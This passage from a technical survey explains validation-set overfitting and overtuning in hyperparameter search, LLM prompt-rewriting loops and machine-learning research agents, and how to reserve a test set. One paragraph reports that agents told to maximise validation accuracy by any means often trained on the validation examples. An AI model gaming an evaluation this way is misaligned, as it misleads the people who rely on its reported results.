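To separate the effect of adaptivity from the effect of selection, they measured the gap between test and validation error for every configuration, including those that were not selected. A random search draws the 250th configuration the same way as the first, so neither should have a gap when averaged over many runs. If the average gap grows during a search, selection cannot be the cause, because the average includes every configuration tried at that step.

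On adult, one of their data sets, with 48,842 examples and two classes, random search showed no trend. With Bayesian optimisation, the early configurations had almost no gap, while those near the end looked about 0.8 points better than they were. The configuration finally chosen looked 2.2 points better than it was. For 250 equally good, independent configurations, the formula gives a bias of more than four points at that error rate and validation size. So the bias in this adaptive search was well below the worst case for a fixed list, and far below the rate of the majority vote.

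The configuration chosen by Bayesian optimisation had an average optimistic bias of 3.3 points on two-class data sets and 2.9 points on those with more classes, with a median of 2.3 points in both groups. The gap grew significantly during the search on 25 of the 29 two-class data sets, 16 of the 19 with more classes and only 3 of the 16 regression problems. The paper does not explain why the gap grew on so few regression problems. It also reports significantly less adaptive overfitting with more classes, as expected in theory, but the evidence is modest ($p = 0.03$) and the earlier thesis found no such benefit.

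More validation data helped random search more than Bayesian optimisation. On the adult dataset, the bias of the configuration chosen by Bayesian optimisation was 1.1 times that of random search with 100 validation examples, and 3.3 times with 5,000. Schröder and colleagues take this as a sign that adaptive overfitting persists even with thousands of examples.

Adaptivity may not explain all of that difference. Bayesian optimisation spends its later steps among good configurations with similar errors, while most configurations in a random search are clearly worse than the best. Choosing among configurations with similar errors increases the bias even without adaptivity, so the ratio probably overstates adaptivity's effect. Bayesian optimisation still found models that performed better on the test data than those found by random search, so its larger bias is not a reason to avoid it.

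### Language models that rewrite their own instructions

Some adaptive searches now use a language model to propose the next candidate. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) studies loops in which a model rewrites its own instructions. In each generation, the model uses its current instruction and four failures to write four new versions. The loop scores these on a small selection set, which acts as a validation set, and keeps the best one if it beats the current instruction. Every generation uses the same selection set.

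Their model of one generation splits each measured gain into the true gain, an error common to all four rewrites, and an error specific to each. The common error comes from comparing every rewrite with the same current instruction on the same items. Before the loop decides whether to accept the best rewrite, and with a fresh selection set, its gain is overstated on average by

$$(1 - h^2)\,\sigma\, d_K,$$

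where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the measured gains within a generation, $h^2$ is the share of their variance that reflects real differences, and $d_K$ is the distance used earlier for the lowest of $K$ errors (1.03 for four candidates). If measured gains vary by 6 points and a quarter of the variance is real, the overstatement is about 4.6 points. If all of it is real, there is none.

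Keeping only apparent improvements adds to the bias when most proposals are harmful. Suppose a rewrite's true effect is one standard error below zero. Its measured gain is unbiased before selection, but the loop accepts the rewrite only when measurement error is large enough to make the gain positive. Among accepted rewrites of this kind, the measured gain overstates the true effect by 1.53 standard errors on average. Most proposals were in fact harmful, since only 4 to 39% of rewrites after the first generation improved on the current instruction, depending on the setting.

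When a loop reuses its selection set, an instruction that won partly by luck has an inflated score that the next candidate must beat. Hu and Tang call this possible mechanism "lock-in". It could protect the loop from harmful changes or stop it from accepting real improvements. When the loop replaced an instruction it had selected itself, the selection set overstated the new gain by less than the fresh-data model predicts (5.2 points against 9.7 with 16 selection items). This is consistent with lock-in but does not prove it.

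They then ran a pre-registered experiment, fixing its design and hypotheses in writing beforehand. It used two sizes of the Qwen2.5 language model and three tasks: classifying questions (TREC), classifying bank customers' requests (Banking77) and school mathematics (GSM8K). Each loop used 16, 64 or 256 selection items, and they measured true accuracy on 600 separate items. By the end, the selection score exceeded true accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 items, and by 1 to 5 points with 256. With 16 items on Banking77, the selection score rose by 12.5 points while true accuracy fell by 0.6 points.

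These gaps are large mainly because 16 items is a small sample. At an error of 20%, the standard error is 10 points with 16 items and 2.5 points with 256. The gap also shrank by roughly a factor of four, much as it would for a fixed list.

On TREC, more selection data produced a better instruction for the smaller model, which gained 24.2 points with 256 items and 13.7 with 16. On GSM8K, the amount of data made no clear difference, and no version gained more than 3.1 points.

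Hu and Tang also tested stricter rules for accepting a rewrite:

- A significance test accepted the best candidate only if its improvement was unlikely to be chance. It gave up 7.4 and 12.3 points of the available gain on TREC with the two models.
- A rule that chose on half of the items and confirmed on the other half ended 1.6 points below simple keep-if-better acceptance, averaged over all settings.
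- A threshold calibrated on earlier pilot runs ended 2.1 points below it.

The last two differences were not statistically significant, but neither rule showed the intended improvement. Both had seemed sensible for a single decision on fresh data, and the calibrated threshold did help in that setting.

The same problem affects existing tools for improving prompts. With 16 validation items, the optimiser GEPA reported a gain of 38.8 points on TREC when the real gain was 19.2. On GSM8K it reported a gain of 6.2 points for a program that was actually 0.9 points worse.

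Scoring the starting and final instructions on 64 items that the loop never used for selection removed the average bias in the reported gain. This took 128 evaluations, a tenth as many as a loop with 16 items uses to score its candidates. A single estimate was still typically off by about 6 points, which is as large as many of the gains.

### Agents with thousands of validation examples

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, found far less bias in agents that wrote and revised training code. The eight tasks included image classification and language modelling, each with at least 5,000 validation examples. In one experiment, the agent learned only whether each new model beat its previous best. On the five classification tasks, the gap between validation and held-out accuracy was at most 1.9 points. These agents did as well on held-out data as agents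 that saw the full score.

Their explanation is that the agent's final strategy needs little information from the validation set. In a second experiment, another model compressed each successful strategy into at most 32 tokens (words or pieces of words), and a fresh agent tried to reproduce the result using only that message and the training data. The fresh agent's result was within 5% of the original or better in 38 of 41 cases. The number of possible short messages is fixed in advance, so a union bound over all of them covers the reproduced model, however adaptive the original search was.

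The researchers then gave agents direct access to the validation examples and told them to maximise validation accuracy by any means. In 38 of 102 cases, the validation result was more than 10% better, in relative terms, than the held-out result. The agents often did this by training on the validation examples, which goes well beyond tuning. Fresh agents working from short descriptions could not reproduce any of those 38 results.

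Agents can also do worse when they design their own evaluation. In *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) studied agents on MLE-bench, a benchmark of past Kaggle competitions. The agents searched for solutions for up to 24 hours, guided by cross-validation scores. For one widely used agent, AIDE, the validation score kept improving while the test score levelled off and then fell slightly. Choosing each agent's final solution by test score instead of validation score raised the share of runs that would have won a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points.

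That figure overstates what a better choice of solution could recover, because some of the extra medals come from luck on the test set.

*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the agents were really overfitting. In the earlier setup, agents computed their own scores, often on different splits of the data. The new system used the same split for every candidate, hid its labels and computed the scores outside the agent. With these changes, the agent's average percentile rank against human competitors rose from 71.8 after 24 hours to 76.0 after 72. Without them, it went from 56.8 to 56.3. Choosing the final solution on the data used during the search gave almost the same result as choosing it on data the search had not used. The researchers concluded that noisy evaluation had caused the earlier decline and that the agents had not memorised the validation data.

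Noisy evaluation and selection bias are closely related, though. On a shared split, the difficulty of the examples affects all candidates alike and cancels out of the comparison. When each candidate has its own split, the search is more likely to keep a solution because its split was easy. The experiment also changed several things at once, including who computed the scores, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from using a fixed split. Some of the earlier failures were bugs, such as evaluation code that gave a perfect score regardless of the data.

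Validation and test scores can also differ for reasons unrelated to the search. *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (2026) found that validation scores correctly predicted test performance only 72.2% of the time, and attributes this to shifts in the data as well as overfitting. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, has fixed reference designs for some tasks. Since no search chose these designs using the agent's scores, the gap between their scores on the development cases and the hidden ones shows how much harder the hidden cases are. On a task of designing concrete buildings, the agents' gap was 0.107 reward points larger than that of the best-known designs, but about half of this excess was related to building size, which counted for more in the hidden set.

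## How large the bias is, and when tuning picks a worse model

A validation error that is too low makes the chosen model look better than it is, but the model may still be the best one the search found. A search can also return a worse model than it would have with less tuning. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer separate these two problems in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* and call the second overtuning.

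### A gap without overtuning

At any point in a search, the leader is the configuration with the lowest validation error so far. Write $\lambda_t$ for the leader after $t$ configurations, $\mathrm{val}(\lambda_t)$ for its validation error and $\mathrm{err}(\lambda_t)$ for its generalisation error. Then

$$\mathrm{gap}_t = \mathrm{err}(\lambda_t) - \mathrm{val}(\lambda_t), \qquad \mathrm{overtuning}_t = \mathrm{err}(\lambda_t) - \min_{s \le t} \mathrm{err}(\lambda_s).$$

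The gap is the difference between the validation error and the generalisation error of the leader, the configuration with the lowest validation error so far. Its average over many searches is the optimistic bias. Overtuning compares the leader's generalisation error with those of all earlier leaders, which are the configurations the analyst would have chosen by stopping sooner.

A short search shows the difference. The first two rows use numbers from an example by Schneider and colleagues.

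| Configuration | Validation error | Generalisation error | Leader | Gap | Overtuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 40% | 1 | 10 points | 0 |
| 2 | 20% | 35% | 2 | 15 points | 0 |
| 3 | 22% | 33% | 2 | 15 points | 0 |
| 4 | 19% | 36% | 4 | 17 points | 1 point |

After trying two configurations, the analyst would report an error of 20% for a model that is wrong 35% of the time. This is not overtuning, because configuration 2 is better than configuration 1. Configuration 4 then has the lowest validation error, at 19%, but its generalisation error is one percentage point higher than that of configuration 2, so the analyst would have a better model if they had stopped earlier.

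Configuration 3 does best of the four on the test set, but it never leads on validation, so the overtuning measure doesn't include it. Schneider and colleagues count this loss separately as test regret, which compares the test performance of the current validation leader with that of the best configuration tried so far. Test regret is 3 points at the end of this search.

Relative overtuning is overtuning divided by the largest improvement that any leader made over the first configuration, which allows comparison between searches on different data sets. In the table, this improvement is 5 points, from 40% to 35%, so the relative overtuning is 0.2, meaning the search lost a fifth of its gain. A value above 1, called severe overtuning, means that the chosen configuration is worse than the first one tried.

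Overtuning can happen only if some leader's validation error differs from its generalisation error, because otherwise a lower validation error would always mean a better model. Such a gap does not always cause overtuning, though, because a gap that is the same for every configuration leaves their order unchanged.

The gap in a single run has causes other than selection. *TabBioMed* (2026), a benchmark of 94 biomedical data sets, measures the gap at four tuning budgets and attributes it partly to differences between the splits and to the larger training set used for the final model.

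### The best of 124 classifiers on scrambled labels

Two early studies measured the gap on real data sets that are small by current standards. The earlier one, *Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation* (Boulesteix and Strobl, 2009), used two microarray data sets, which record the activity of thousands of genes in each tissue sample. The colon cancer data covered 2,000 genes in 62 samples, 40 of them tumours. The prostate cancer data covered 5,908 genes in 102 samples, 52 of them tumours.

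They combined ten classification methods with different numbers of genes, ways of selecting genes and other settings to get 124 variants. They then scrambled the labels, so that the genes had no connection to the diagnosis but kept their realistic correlations with one another. For each of 20 scramblings, they ran five-fold cross-validation on all 124 variants and recorded the lowest error.

The median of the lowest errors was 31% on the colon data and 41% on the prostate data. When there is nothing to learn, no classifier can beat one that always gives the more common answer, which would be wrong on 35% of the colon samples and 49% of the prostate samples. The lowest errors were therefore typically at least 4 and 8 percentage points too low. The bias was probably larger, because the typical variant had an error of 43% on the colon data and 52% on the prostate data.

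Choosing among methods accounted for most of this. With the number of genes and the way of selecting them fixed, the lowest error on the colon data was already 34%, and letting both vary reduced it only to 31%. Varma and Simon had earlier studied the bias from tuning a single method. Different methods make different mistakes, so their error estimates are less correlated than those of similar configurations, and the lowest estimate falls further below the true error.

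Boulesteix and Strobl also ran the 124 variants with the correct labels on random subsets containing 60% to 95% of the samples. The lowest error stayed at about 12 to 13% on the colon data and 5 to 6% on the prostate data, whatever the size of the subset. Each classifier does worse with fewer samples, but the 124 errors also become noisier, which makes the lowest one lower, and the two effects roughly cancelled. Someone who saw only the lowest errors would have concluded that more data did not help.

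One suggestion is to report the lowest error alongside the lowest error obtained with scrambled labels. On the colon data, the lowest error was 11% with the correct labels and 31% with scrambled ones. The scrambled-label baseline reflects both the number of variants the analyst tried and how common each class is.

### Tuning once, or again in every fold

Most tuning compares configurations of one method on data with real patterns, so the bias should be smaller than with ten methods and scrambled labels. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, measured it for kernel ridge regression, a classifier that predicts from a new example's similarity to the training examples. Its two hyperparameters were the regularisation strength and the width of the kernel, which sets how quickly similarity falls with distance.

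One study compared two ways of getting a ten-fold cross-validation error on 13 benchmark data sets. The first tuned the hyperparameters once on all the data and then cross-validated the chosen configuration. The second tuned them again inside every fold, using only that fold's training data, so the held-out examples had no influence on the configuration.

On all 13 data sets, tuning the hyperparameters once gave a lower error than tuning them in every fold. The difference ranged from 0.02 to 1.19 percentage points, with a median of 0.2, and was statistically significant on 11 of the data sets. It was largest on breast cancer data, where the error was 26.3% with tuning once and 27.5% with tuning in every fold.

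A bias of 0.2 points would not matter to most users of a classifier, but it matters to researchers who compare methods. On a data set of German credit applicants, Cawley and Talbot found errors of 23.4%, 23.5% and 23.5% for three classifiers when they tuned each one on every split. Tuning kernel ridge regression only once, instead of on every split, lowered its apparent error on that data by 0.22 points, more than the differences between the classifiers. Researchers who tune directly on the test set make a similar mistake, and *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) found significant overfitting from this practice on every benchmark examined.

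### A protocol that favoured one classifier

The same 13 benchmarks come with ready-made splits into training and test data, usually 100 per benchmark. Many researchers saved computing time by tuning on only the first five splits. They took the median of the five values found for each hyperparameter and used it on every split.

For kernel ridge regression, this "median" protocol gave a lower error than tuning on every split in 11 of the 13 benchmarks, by up to one point. Cawley and Talbot then ranked the three classifiers on each benchmark, with 1 as the best, and averaged the ranks:

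| How each classifier was scored | Kernel ridge regression | Gaussian process | Kernel logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three with tuning on every split | 1.92 | 2.00 | 2.08 |
| Only kernel ridge regression with the median protocol | 1.23 | 2.38 | 2.38 |
| All three with the median protocol | 1.54 | 2.23 | 2.23 |

The classifiers did equally well when they were tuned on every split. When only kernel ridge regression used the median protocol, it appeared significantly better than the others, although its actual performance had not changed.

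Using the median protocol for all three methods still did not make the comparison fair. The differences in rank were not statistically significant, but the protocol lowered the measured error of kernel ridge regression significantly more than that of the Gaussian process classifier on five of the 13 benchmarks. The bias would not change the ranking if it were equal across methods, but a protocol that hides overfitting during tuning favours methods that overfit more.

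Some of the bias arises because training examples in the first five splits reappear as test examples in other splits. Cawley and Talbot checked whether this was the only cause by generating artificial data with no overlap, and the bias remained. The median of five noisy hyperparameter choices is usually better than a single choice, so the protocol evaluates a better-tuned model than an analyst with one training set would get.

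### Test error that rises while validation error falls

Cawley and Talbot also showed overtuning directly. They generated 1,000 data sets of 64 examples each from a known distribution, which let them calculate the true error of any model. On each data set, an optimiser adjusted the hyperparameters in small steps to lower the four-fold cross-validation error.

Averaged over the 1,000 data sets, the cross-validation error fell throughout the 100 steps. The true error fell for the first 30 to 40 steps and then slowly rose, as the optimiser began to fit random peculiarities of the sample. On one of the data sets plotted separately, the rise was much steeper. The problem had only two input features and the model only three hyperparameters.

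They then tested whether this happens on the 13 real benchmarks by giving the classifier more hyperparameters. The standard kernel has one width for all the features, and the more flexible one has a separate width for each. Setting all the widths equal turns the flexible kernel into the standard one, so the best flexible model is at least as good as the best standard model. If the flexible kernel does worse, the cause must be the choice of widths. They chose hyperparameters by minimising the sum of squared errors on the training examples, with each example predicted by a model trained without it.

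| Data set | Training examples | Features | Criterion: one width | Criterion: width per feature | Test error: one width | Test error: width per feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart | 170 | 13 | 42.6 | 37.0 | 16.7% | 22.8% |
| Waveform | 400 | 21 | 61.7 | 56.4 | 9.8% | 11.8% |
| German | 700 | 20 | 228.3 | 221.7 | 23.5% | 25.8% |
| Image | 1,300 | 18 | 74.1 | 44.5 | 3.0% | 2.2% |

On the heart data, using a flexible kernel with 14 hyperparameters instead of a kernel with two improved the tuning criterion by 13% but raised the test error by six percentage points. The flexible kernel had a better criterion but a higher test error on eight of the 13 benchmarks. It performed significantly better only on the image data, which had the most training examples.

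A Gaussian process classifier showed the same pattern on the heart data, where its test error rose from 16.7% to 19.8%. It was tuned without held-out data, using the Bayesian evidence, which is the probability of the training labels under the model. Tuning can therefore overfit whenever it optimises a criterion computed from a limited sample.

Cawley and Talbot argue that the variance of a criterion matters at least as much as its bias when choosing a configuration. In one experiment, they kept the training set fixed and drew 100 validation sets of 64 examples each. The validation error was an unbiased estimate for each configuration, but the configurations that minimised it ranged from severe underfitting to severe overfitting. With 256 examples per set, the choices clustered much more closely around the best configuration.

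### How often tuning does harm

These experiments show that overtuning can happen, but not how common it is. Schneider and colleagues estimated its frequency by reanalysing seven published collections of tuning results, which recorded a validation score and a score on separate test data for every configuration. The searches were random, or used a grid from which the researchers could simulate a random search.

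| Collection | Algorithms and data | Configurations per search |
|---|---|---|
| FCNet | Neural networks on 4 regression data sets | 62,208 |
| LCBench | Neural networks on 35 classification data sets | 2,000 |
| PD1 | Deep neural networks on 18 tasks | 1,300 or more |
| Reshuffling | 4 algorithms on 10 data sets | 500 |
| WDTB | 8 algorithms on 45 data sets | about 400 |
| TabRepo | 9 algorithms on 175 data sets | 30 or more |
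| TabZilla | About 20 algorithms on 176 data sets | about 29 |

They first excluded the 38.5% of searches in which the best leader improved on the first configuration by less than 0.001 (on a scale where accuracy runs from 0 to 1). Relative overtuning divides by this improvement, so it is unstable when the improvement is tiny and undefined when it is zero.

Among the remaining searches, about 60% had no overtuning, and 70%, including those, lost less than a tenth of the gain from tuning. In about 10%, overtuning was so severe that the analyst would have done better to keep the first configuration.

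That 10% is a share of the searches they kept, or about 6% of all searches. The true figure for all searches is probably higher, because the final configuration could also have been worse than the first in the searches they set aside, where tuning had almost nothing to gain.

The method may also overstate how common mild overtuning is. Overtuning is defined by true generalisation errors, but the researchers could only estimate these from test sets. The lowest of several noisy test errors tends to be too low, for the same reason that the lowest validation error does. Comparing the final leader's test error with the lowest among earlier leaders can therefore show a small loss even when there was none, particularly with small test sets.

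In the Reshuffling and TabRepo collections, more than half of the searches had some overtuning and more than 15% had severe overtuning. LCBench and PD1 had very little. FCNet had almost none, even though its searches were by far the longest, so a long search does not by itself harm the model.

### What makes overtuning more likely

Schneider and colleagues then examined the Reshuffling collection in detail, because its designers had tested every combination of algorithm, performance measure, data size and type of validation. It contains 14,400 random searches on binary classification problems, with 500, 1,000 or 5,000 examples for training and validation together. Schneider and colleagues fitted a regression model to predict the odds of overtuning (the probability that it occurs divided by the probability that it does not). The next table gives their coefficients as multipliers of these odds.

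| Change | Odds of overtuning multiplied by |
|---|---|
| 1,000 examples instead of 500 | 0.76 |
| 5,000 examples instead of 500 | 0.53 |
| Five-fold cross-validation instead of one validation split | 0.75 |
| Five-fold cross-validation repeated five times, instead of one split | 0.62 |
| Neural network instead of elastic net | 3.3 |
| XGBoost instead of elastic net | 3.8 |
| CatBoost instead of elastic net | 5.0 |

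The elastic net is a linear classifier with two regularisation hyperparameters. XGBoost and CatBoost combine many decision trees and can fit much more complicated patterns. Flexible algorithms were more prone to overtuning here, but the ranking varied. In WDTB and TabZilla, neural networks overtuned more than most tree-based methods.

When overtuning occurred, more data and repeated cross-validation also made it smaller. The odds of overtuning rose during roughly the first three quarters of a search and then levelled off.

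The effect of the performance measure is less clear. The odds of overtuning were slightly higher with log loss, which penalises a model according to the probability it gave to the correct answer, than with accuracy, but the overtuning was less than half as large. The other collections mostly showed more overtuning with accuracy than with log loss. Problems with two classes were more prone to overtuning than problems with many classes.

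Bayesian optimisation was slightly more likely than random search to overtune. The odds were 9% higher with the program HEBO and 21% higher with SMAC3, but the overtuning was about a quarter smaller when it occurred. HEBO also had lower test regret than random search, while SMAC3 had about the same. This fits the earlier comparison in which Bayesian optimisation had a larger optimistic bias but still found better models.

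With so many searches, even negligible effects are statistically significant, and Schneider and colleagues present the analysis as exploratory. Their model also assumes that the factors act independently, so it cannot show, for example, whether repeated cross-validation helps CatBoost more than the elastic net.

*Physics-Informed Machine Learning Under Small-Data Constraints* (2026), a small study that predicts the results of abrasive water jet cutting, illustrates how tuning with very little data can pick a worse model. One of its models fits a physical formula and then a Gaussian process to the errors that remain. Sixty steps of Bayesian optimisation, with about 16 validation examples per fold, raised this model's typical error from 0.432 to 0.504 mm. The same tuning lowered the error of two other models by 0.078 and 0.093 mm, so the researchers recommend tuning selectively when data is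 scarce.

### Ways to tune with less overfitting

More data reduces both the gap and overtuning, but when an analyst cannot get more, as is often the case, repeated cross-validation makes better use of what there is. In the Reshuffling collection, replacing one validation split with five repeats of five-fold cross-validation narrowed the final gap by 0.028 on average and lowered test regret by 0.007. This requires 25 training runs per configuration instead of one, or 12,500 for a search over 500 configurations.

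Tuning fewer hyperparameters also helps, as the experiment with kernel widths suggests. Cawley and Talbot list other options, including penalising extreme hyperparameter values and averaging the predictions of models with different hyperparameters. For very small data sets, they prefer a fully Bayesian approach, which averages over all plausible hyperparameter values instead of selecting one. Schneider and colleagues consider this approach impractical for modern models.

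Stopping the search early could reduce overtuning, where an earlier leader was better than the final choice, but it is hard to know when to stop. In 2022, Makarova and colleagues proposed stopping Bayesian optimisation when the largest plausible improvement is smaller than the standard deviation of the leader's validation error. Schneider and colleagues tested this rule with HEBO and five-fold cross-validation. It cut the odds of overtuning by about 40%, but the final model was worse almost as often as it was better.

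Overtuning is a poor way to compare searches of different lengths. In an example from Schneider and colleagues, one search tries a single configuration with an error of 35%, so it has no overtuning. Another tries ten configurations, reaches 20% and finishes at 22%, which is two percentage points of overtuning, but it returns a much better model.

An analyst can also be more cautious when choosing the final configuration. Schneider and colleagues review several ways to do this:

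- Ng proposed in 1997 to choose a configuration at some percentile of the validation errors instead of the lowest. This works well when the errors are noisy, but can be too conservative otherwise.
- The one-standard-error rule picks the simplest model whose cross-validation error is within one standard error of the lowest. A 2024 simulation of medical prediction models found that it could make predicted probabilities badly wrong in small samples.
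- Choosing the final configuration on a separate set of examples made models worse in Lévesque's 2018 study of 118 data sets, because it left less data for the search.
- Bayesian optimisation can choose the configuration with the lowest error predicted by its statistical model instead of the lowest measured error. This helped in Lévesque's study, probably because the model smooths out some of the noise.

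### A new split for every configuration

Analysts normally evaluate every configuration on the same split of the data. Nagler, Schneider and colleagues (2024) found in *Reshuffling Resampling Splits Can Improve Generalization of Hyperparameter Optimization* that reshuffling, which means drawing a new random split into training and validation examples for each configuration, often leads to a better final model. It requires no extra training runs. The improvement is surprising because comparisons on shared examples are more precise.

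Suppose the analyst has 5,000 reviews for tuning and validates each configuration on 1,000 of them. Configurations A and B both have an error of 20% and make exactly the same mistakes, and configuration C has an error of 22%. Using the normal approximation, the analyst mistakenly chooses C with these probabilities:

| Correlation between C's validation error and that of A and B on a shared split | Same split for all | New split for each |
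|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13% | 6% |
| 0.9 | less than 0.1% | 4% |

With one split, A and B are always lucky or unlucky together. If C makes different mistakes, a split that is hard for A and B lets C beat both of them. With a new split for each, A and B have largely separate luck, and at least one of them will usually beat C. But if C makes nearly the same mistakes as A and B, the shared split already compares them very precisely, and reshuffling loses that precision.

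Nagler and colleagues reach the same conclusion for searches in general. They model the validation errors of a fixed list of configurations as normally distributed and bound the expected difference between the chosen configuration $\hat\lambda$ and the best one $\lambda^*$:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{err}(\hat\lambda) - \mathrm{err}(\lambda^*)\big] \le \sigma\sqrt{d}\,\big[8 + B - A\big].$$

Here $\sigma$ measures the noise in the validation errors and $d$ is the number of hyperparameters. $B$ reflects the chance that a bad configuration wins by luck, and $A$ reflects the chance that a near-best one does. Reshuffling increases both. It is most likely to help when many configurations are nearly as good as the best and their validation errors are not too strongly correlated. The bound is too loose to predict the size of the benefit, but simulations with 10,000 repetitions per setting showed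 the same pattern.

The theory also predicts that reshuffling matters most with a single validation split. Two random fifths of the data share a fifth of their examples on average, so reshuffling reduces the correlation between validation errors to about a fifth of what it was. In k-fold cross-validation, every configuration is scored on all the examples with or without reshuffling, so reshuffling should make almost no difference.

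Their experiments, which produced the Reshuffling collection, largely agreed. They scored models by ROC AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. With a single split, reshuffling clearly improved the final model, which was often about as good as one chosen by five-fold cross-validation, with a fifth of the training runs. The improvement also appeared with Bayesian optimisation. With log loss and small samples, however, reshuffling usually made the final model worse. The experiments covered only tabular data with two classes. The research agents in *AIRA2* did better with a fixed split, although that experiment changed other things too.

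Reshuffling also widens the gap between the chosen model's validation error and its true error. In the earlier example of 100 equally good configurations with a correlation of 0.9, the optimistic bias was 1.0 point with 1,000 validation reviews. If those 1,000 reviews were a new random fifth of the data for each configuration, the correlation would fall to about 0.18 and the bias would rise to about 2.9 points, with no change in the configurations' true error.

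Schneider and colleagues measured both effects in the searches that used a single split and ROC AUC. Reshuffling lowered test regret by 0.006 and reduced the odds of overtuning by about a quarter, but it widened the gap by 0.055, so the analyst got a better model with a much less accurate estimate of its performance. Across all the performance measures and kinds of validation, reshuffling still widened the gap, by 0.017, but had no detectable effect on test regret.

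## Reserving a test set for one final measurement

Tsamardinos and colleagues point out that the simplest way to avoid the bias after a long search is to score only the chosen model on a second held-out set. With 10,000 reviews, the analyst could set aside 1,000 as a test set at the start and not use them until the tuning is over.

### The procedure

1. Split off the test set before exploring the data, which includes plotting it, cleaning it and choosing features.
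2. Make every choice using the other 9,000 reviews, divided into training and validation sets or into folds.
3. Freeze the model, including its data preparation and the cut-off above which it labels a review positive.
4. Run the frozen model on the test set once.
5. Report the test error with an interval and the number of test reviews, even if the result is disappointing.

Step 2 covers many choices besides hyperparameters. *Nested cross-validation*, a course page from the Swiss university EPFL, lists the model family, the features, the outliers to drop and "which of three attempts to write up". The cut-off in step 3 is easy to overlook. In *Where the Numbers Come From*, Moon, Kim and Pyeon (2026) audited nine published programs that look for attacks in computer activity logs, and found that one program's alarm threshold had been set using its results on the test data.

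A random split works well when the examples are unrelated. But if 1,000 people wrote ten reviews each, a random split would leave most people in the test set with reviews in the training set too. A model that had learned their habits would then do better on the test set than on reviews by new people. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, recommends splitting by person in such cases, unless the classifier will only process texts by the same people.

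Similar molecules cause the same problem in chemistry. *Validation strategies for target prediction methods* (Mathai, Chen and Kirchmair, 2019) describes a study in which random splits gave over-optimistic results because the test compounds resembled the training compounds. Grouping similar compounds and testing on the smaller groups gave more realistic results.

If the model will predict the future, the test set should contain the most recent examples. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, found that ignoring time order overstated ROC AUC by 0.023 on average in 14 data sets with genuine timestamps.

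### Why the bias disappears

Let $D$ stand for the 9,000 reviews used for training and tuning, and $f_D$ for the frozen model that came out of them. Given $D$, the model is fixed and the test reviews are still random draws from the original distribution, so the earlier proof for a fixed model applies:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\widehat{\mathrm{err}}_{\text{test}}(f_D) \mid D\big] = \mathrm{err}(f_D).$$

This is true for every possible $D$, so it holds whether the analyst tried two configurations or 10,000, and whether or not the search was adaptive.

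Measuring error on the test set does not improve the model. If overtuning has led the analyst to choose a worse model than the one that led on validation error earlier in the search, the test error is an unbiased estimate of the worse model's error.

### How many test examples

A 95% margin is about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. Setting this equal to a desired margin $\varepsilon$ and solving for the number of test examples gives

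$$n = \frac{1.96^2\, e(1-e)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

If the error is 20%, estimating it to within one percentage point at 95% confidence takes $n = 3.84 \times 0.16 / 0.0001$, or about 6,100 test reviews. With 1,000 test reviews, the margin is about 2.5 points.

| Margin either way | Examples needed at 5% error | At 20% error | At 50% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 points | 290 | 980 | 1,500 |
| 1 point | 1,800 | 6,100 | 9,600 |
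| 0.5 points | 7,300 | 25,000 | 38,000 |

An analyst who cannot predict the error rate has to plan for 50%, where the variance is highest. On this basis, *Generalization in Classification*, from the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, recommends 10,000 examples for a margin of one percentage point. Hoeffding's inequality, which does not rely on the normal approximation, requires about 15,000 to keep the estimate within that margin in one direction, and about 18,400 in both.

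A one-point margin of error would require 6,100 of the 10,000 reviews for testing, leaving 3,900 for training and validation. With 1,000 test reviews, which many analysts would accept, the margin is 2.5 points, often larger than the whole gain from tuning.

Some measures use only part of the test set. For example, the share of negative reviews that the classifier catches is calculated from the negative reviews alone. If 100 of the 1,000 test reviews are negative and the classifier catches 80% of them, the margin of error is almost eight percentage points.

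The plus-or-minus formula is fine for 205 mistakes in 1,000 reviews, where it gives an interval of about 18% to 23%, but it is unreliable for small test sets and for error rates near zero. In Anglin's simulations with fewer than 50 examples, its nominal 95% intervals sometimes contained the true value 60% of the time or less. The Wilson interval, which behaves roughly as if the test set had two more correct and two more wrong answers, was much more accurate. For 88% accuracy on 30 examples, the plus-or-minus formula gives 76.3% to 99.6%, and Wilson's gives 71.9% to 95.5%. If a model makes no mistakes, the plus-or-minus formula gives an interval of zero width. But according to *Sample Size Planning for Classification Models* (2012), a perfect score on 58 cases is still compatible with a true accuracy of 95%.

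Related test examples widen the interval further. Suppose the 1,000 test reviews come from 100 people who wrote ten each, and differences between people account for a tenth of the variance in whether the classifier is correct. The variance of the test error is then $1 + 0.1 \times (10 - 1) = 1.9$ times as large, and the margin of error rises from 2.5 to 3.4 percentage points.

### Which model the test error describes

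Once the analyst has chosen a configuration, the 1,000 validation reviews are no longer needed for choosing. It makes sense to retrain the chosen configuration on these and the 8,000 training reviews before using the test set. The test error is still an unbiased estimate of the new model's generalisation error, because the test reviews had no influence on that model.

Refitting the model on the training and validation reviews together can be awkward if the analyst used the validation set to decide when to stop training, since no validation reviews are left to make that decision again. The analyst can either train for the same number of passes through the data as before, or skip the refit and test the model trained on 8,000 reviews.

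Many analysts then train one last time on all 10,000 reviews and use that model. The protocol in *Understanding Random Forests* (2014) ends this way. No reviews are left to test this final model, so the only test error available is that of the model trained on 9,000. Mathai and colleagues say that in such cases the score evaluates the process of building the model. Like a cross-validation error, the test error usually slightly overestimates the final model's error, but this is not guaranteed for any single training run.

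### When data is scarce

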